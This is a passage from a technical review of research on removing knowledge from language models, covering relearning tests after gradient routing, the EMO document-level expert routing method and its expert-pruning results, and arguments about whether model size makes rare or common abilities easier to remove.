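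The researchers also tested whether removed abilities return by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages from the removed domain, about half a million tokens. In the 800-million-parameter model, the removed domains came back less readily than after conventional unlearning. But a fixed sample is a weaker test of a larger model, because larger models are trained on more text. The sample was about 1.3% of the roughly 40 million tokens per domain used to train the 800-million-parameter model. If the mixture of text was the same at every size, it would be about 20% of the domain text for the 50-million-parameter model and 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter one. A larger model could therefore seem more resistant because half a million tokens restore a smaller share of its ordinary counterpart's ability. The researchers say that the sample represents an attacker with limited means, and that even filtered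 models would partly recover with much more data.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. It doesn't extend the trend with model size, because it trains small add-on modules for a frozen model and targets unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

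All these methods require developers to decide before training which abilities they may want to remove. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) relaxes this requirement by sorting the training text into clusters of similar meaning and assigning the clusters to separate blocks of parameters.

### Letting documents choose the experts

A model that is already split into experts is not necessarily easier to edit. An ordinary MoE model chooses experts token by token, and Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found in *EMO* that these experts specialise mostly in surface features such as prepositions and proper names. A text on any subject contains prepositions, so every subject needs most of the experts.

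EMO has the same architecture as the standard model it is compared with, and differs only in training. Both have 128 experts per layer, of which 8 run on each token. During training, EMO's router averages its expert scores over all the tokens in a document to pick a pool of experts, and can send each token only to experts in that pool. The pool size varies at random between documents so that the trained model works with pools of any size. The method needs no subject labels because the words in one document are usually about the same thing.

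The researchers trained both models on 1 trillion tokens. Each has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active on any token. For subject areas from standard tests, such as mathematics and health, they then found the experts used most for each subject and deleted the rest.

| Experts kept | Accuracy lost, EMO | Accuracy lost, standard MoE |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
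| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

Both full models score only about 42% to 43% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so the losses are larger than they look. A 15-point loss removes most of the standard model's advantage over guessing, while a 3-point loss removes about a sixth of EMO's. The full EMO model matches the standard one on MMLU but does slightly worse on some other tests, including math word problems (12.0% against 13.9%).

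Showing that some experts are enough to keep an ability doesn't show that deleting them removes it. For example, if two separate groups of experts can each do arithmetic, the model can still do arithmetic after losing either group. To show that mathematics can be removed, the researchers would have to delete the mathematics experts, check that the model fails at mathematics but still handles other subjects, and then retrain it. They suggest switching off experts for risky subjects as a future use. This is plausible because most pairs of subjects in EMO use clearly different experts, especially in later layers, while most pairs in the standard model use similar ones.

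EMO can't show whether abilities become easier or harder to remove as models grow, because its main comparison covers a single model size. It did find that adding the document constraint to a standard MoE model after pretraining produced some modularity, but less than training with the constraint from the start.

### The argument that larger models are easier to edit, and the argument that they are harder

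One argument that abilities are easier to remove from larger models is that these models have more neurons that respond to only one subject. Deleting such a neuron harms little else. Features too rare to have their own neuron in a small model can also get one in a large model. If so, common knowledge gets somewhat easier to remove as models grow, and rare knowledge gets much easier to remove once it has its own neurons.

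Rare abilities may instead get harder to remove as models grow. Selective neurons make up a shrinking share of the total, and under the polarisation effect the rest don't become more selective. A larger model also stores more rare knowledge, most of which has to share neurons, so deleting a rare ability would mean changing many neurons that also serve other purposes. On this view, common knowledge stays as easy to remove as before.

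| Argument | Common knowledge, as models grow | Rare knowledge, as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons become selective | Somewhat easier to remove | Much easier, once it has its own neurons |
| The polysemantic remainder grows | Little change | Harder, because it shares neurons with more features |

The two arguments are partly compatible. Suppose the number of features with their own neurons grows as $N^{0.6}$, like the number of Rosetta neurons. A model with 100 times as many neurons then has about 16 times as many such features. If the small model isolates the 1,000 most important features, the large one isolates the top 16,000. The feature ranked 5,000th becomes easier to remove, but the one ranked 100,000th still shares its neurons. Whether size makes an ability easier to remove therefore depends on how rare the knowledge is.

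Both arguments also imply that, at any given size, common knowledge should be easier to remove than rare knowledge. Krishnan and colleagues found the reverse at every size. One explanation is that models may have more backups for common knowledge, since a model can often do without even a very selective neuron, as Gurnee and colleagues found for French in Pythia. Deleting selective neurons would then limit the damage to other abilities but wouldn't ensure that the target disappears. Krishnan and colleagues also changed the weights by gradient ascent instead of deleting neurons, so their result doesn't directly test either argument.

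The evidence that larger models suffer less collateral damage is strongest for common abilities, such as coding. Pochinkov and Schoots removed coding ability, and code makes up about 10% of the Pile. The abilities that developers most want to remove are much rarer. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues note that even their biology text, at about 4% of the training tokens, is probably more common than dangerous material would be in practice. Roland and colleagues removed rarer domains, each about 0.25% of the training text for the 800-million-parameter model, but they trained their models with a separate module for each domain. The two arguments disagree most about removing rare abilities from ordinary large models, which have no such modules.
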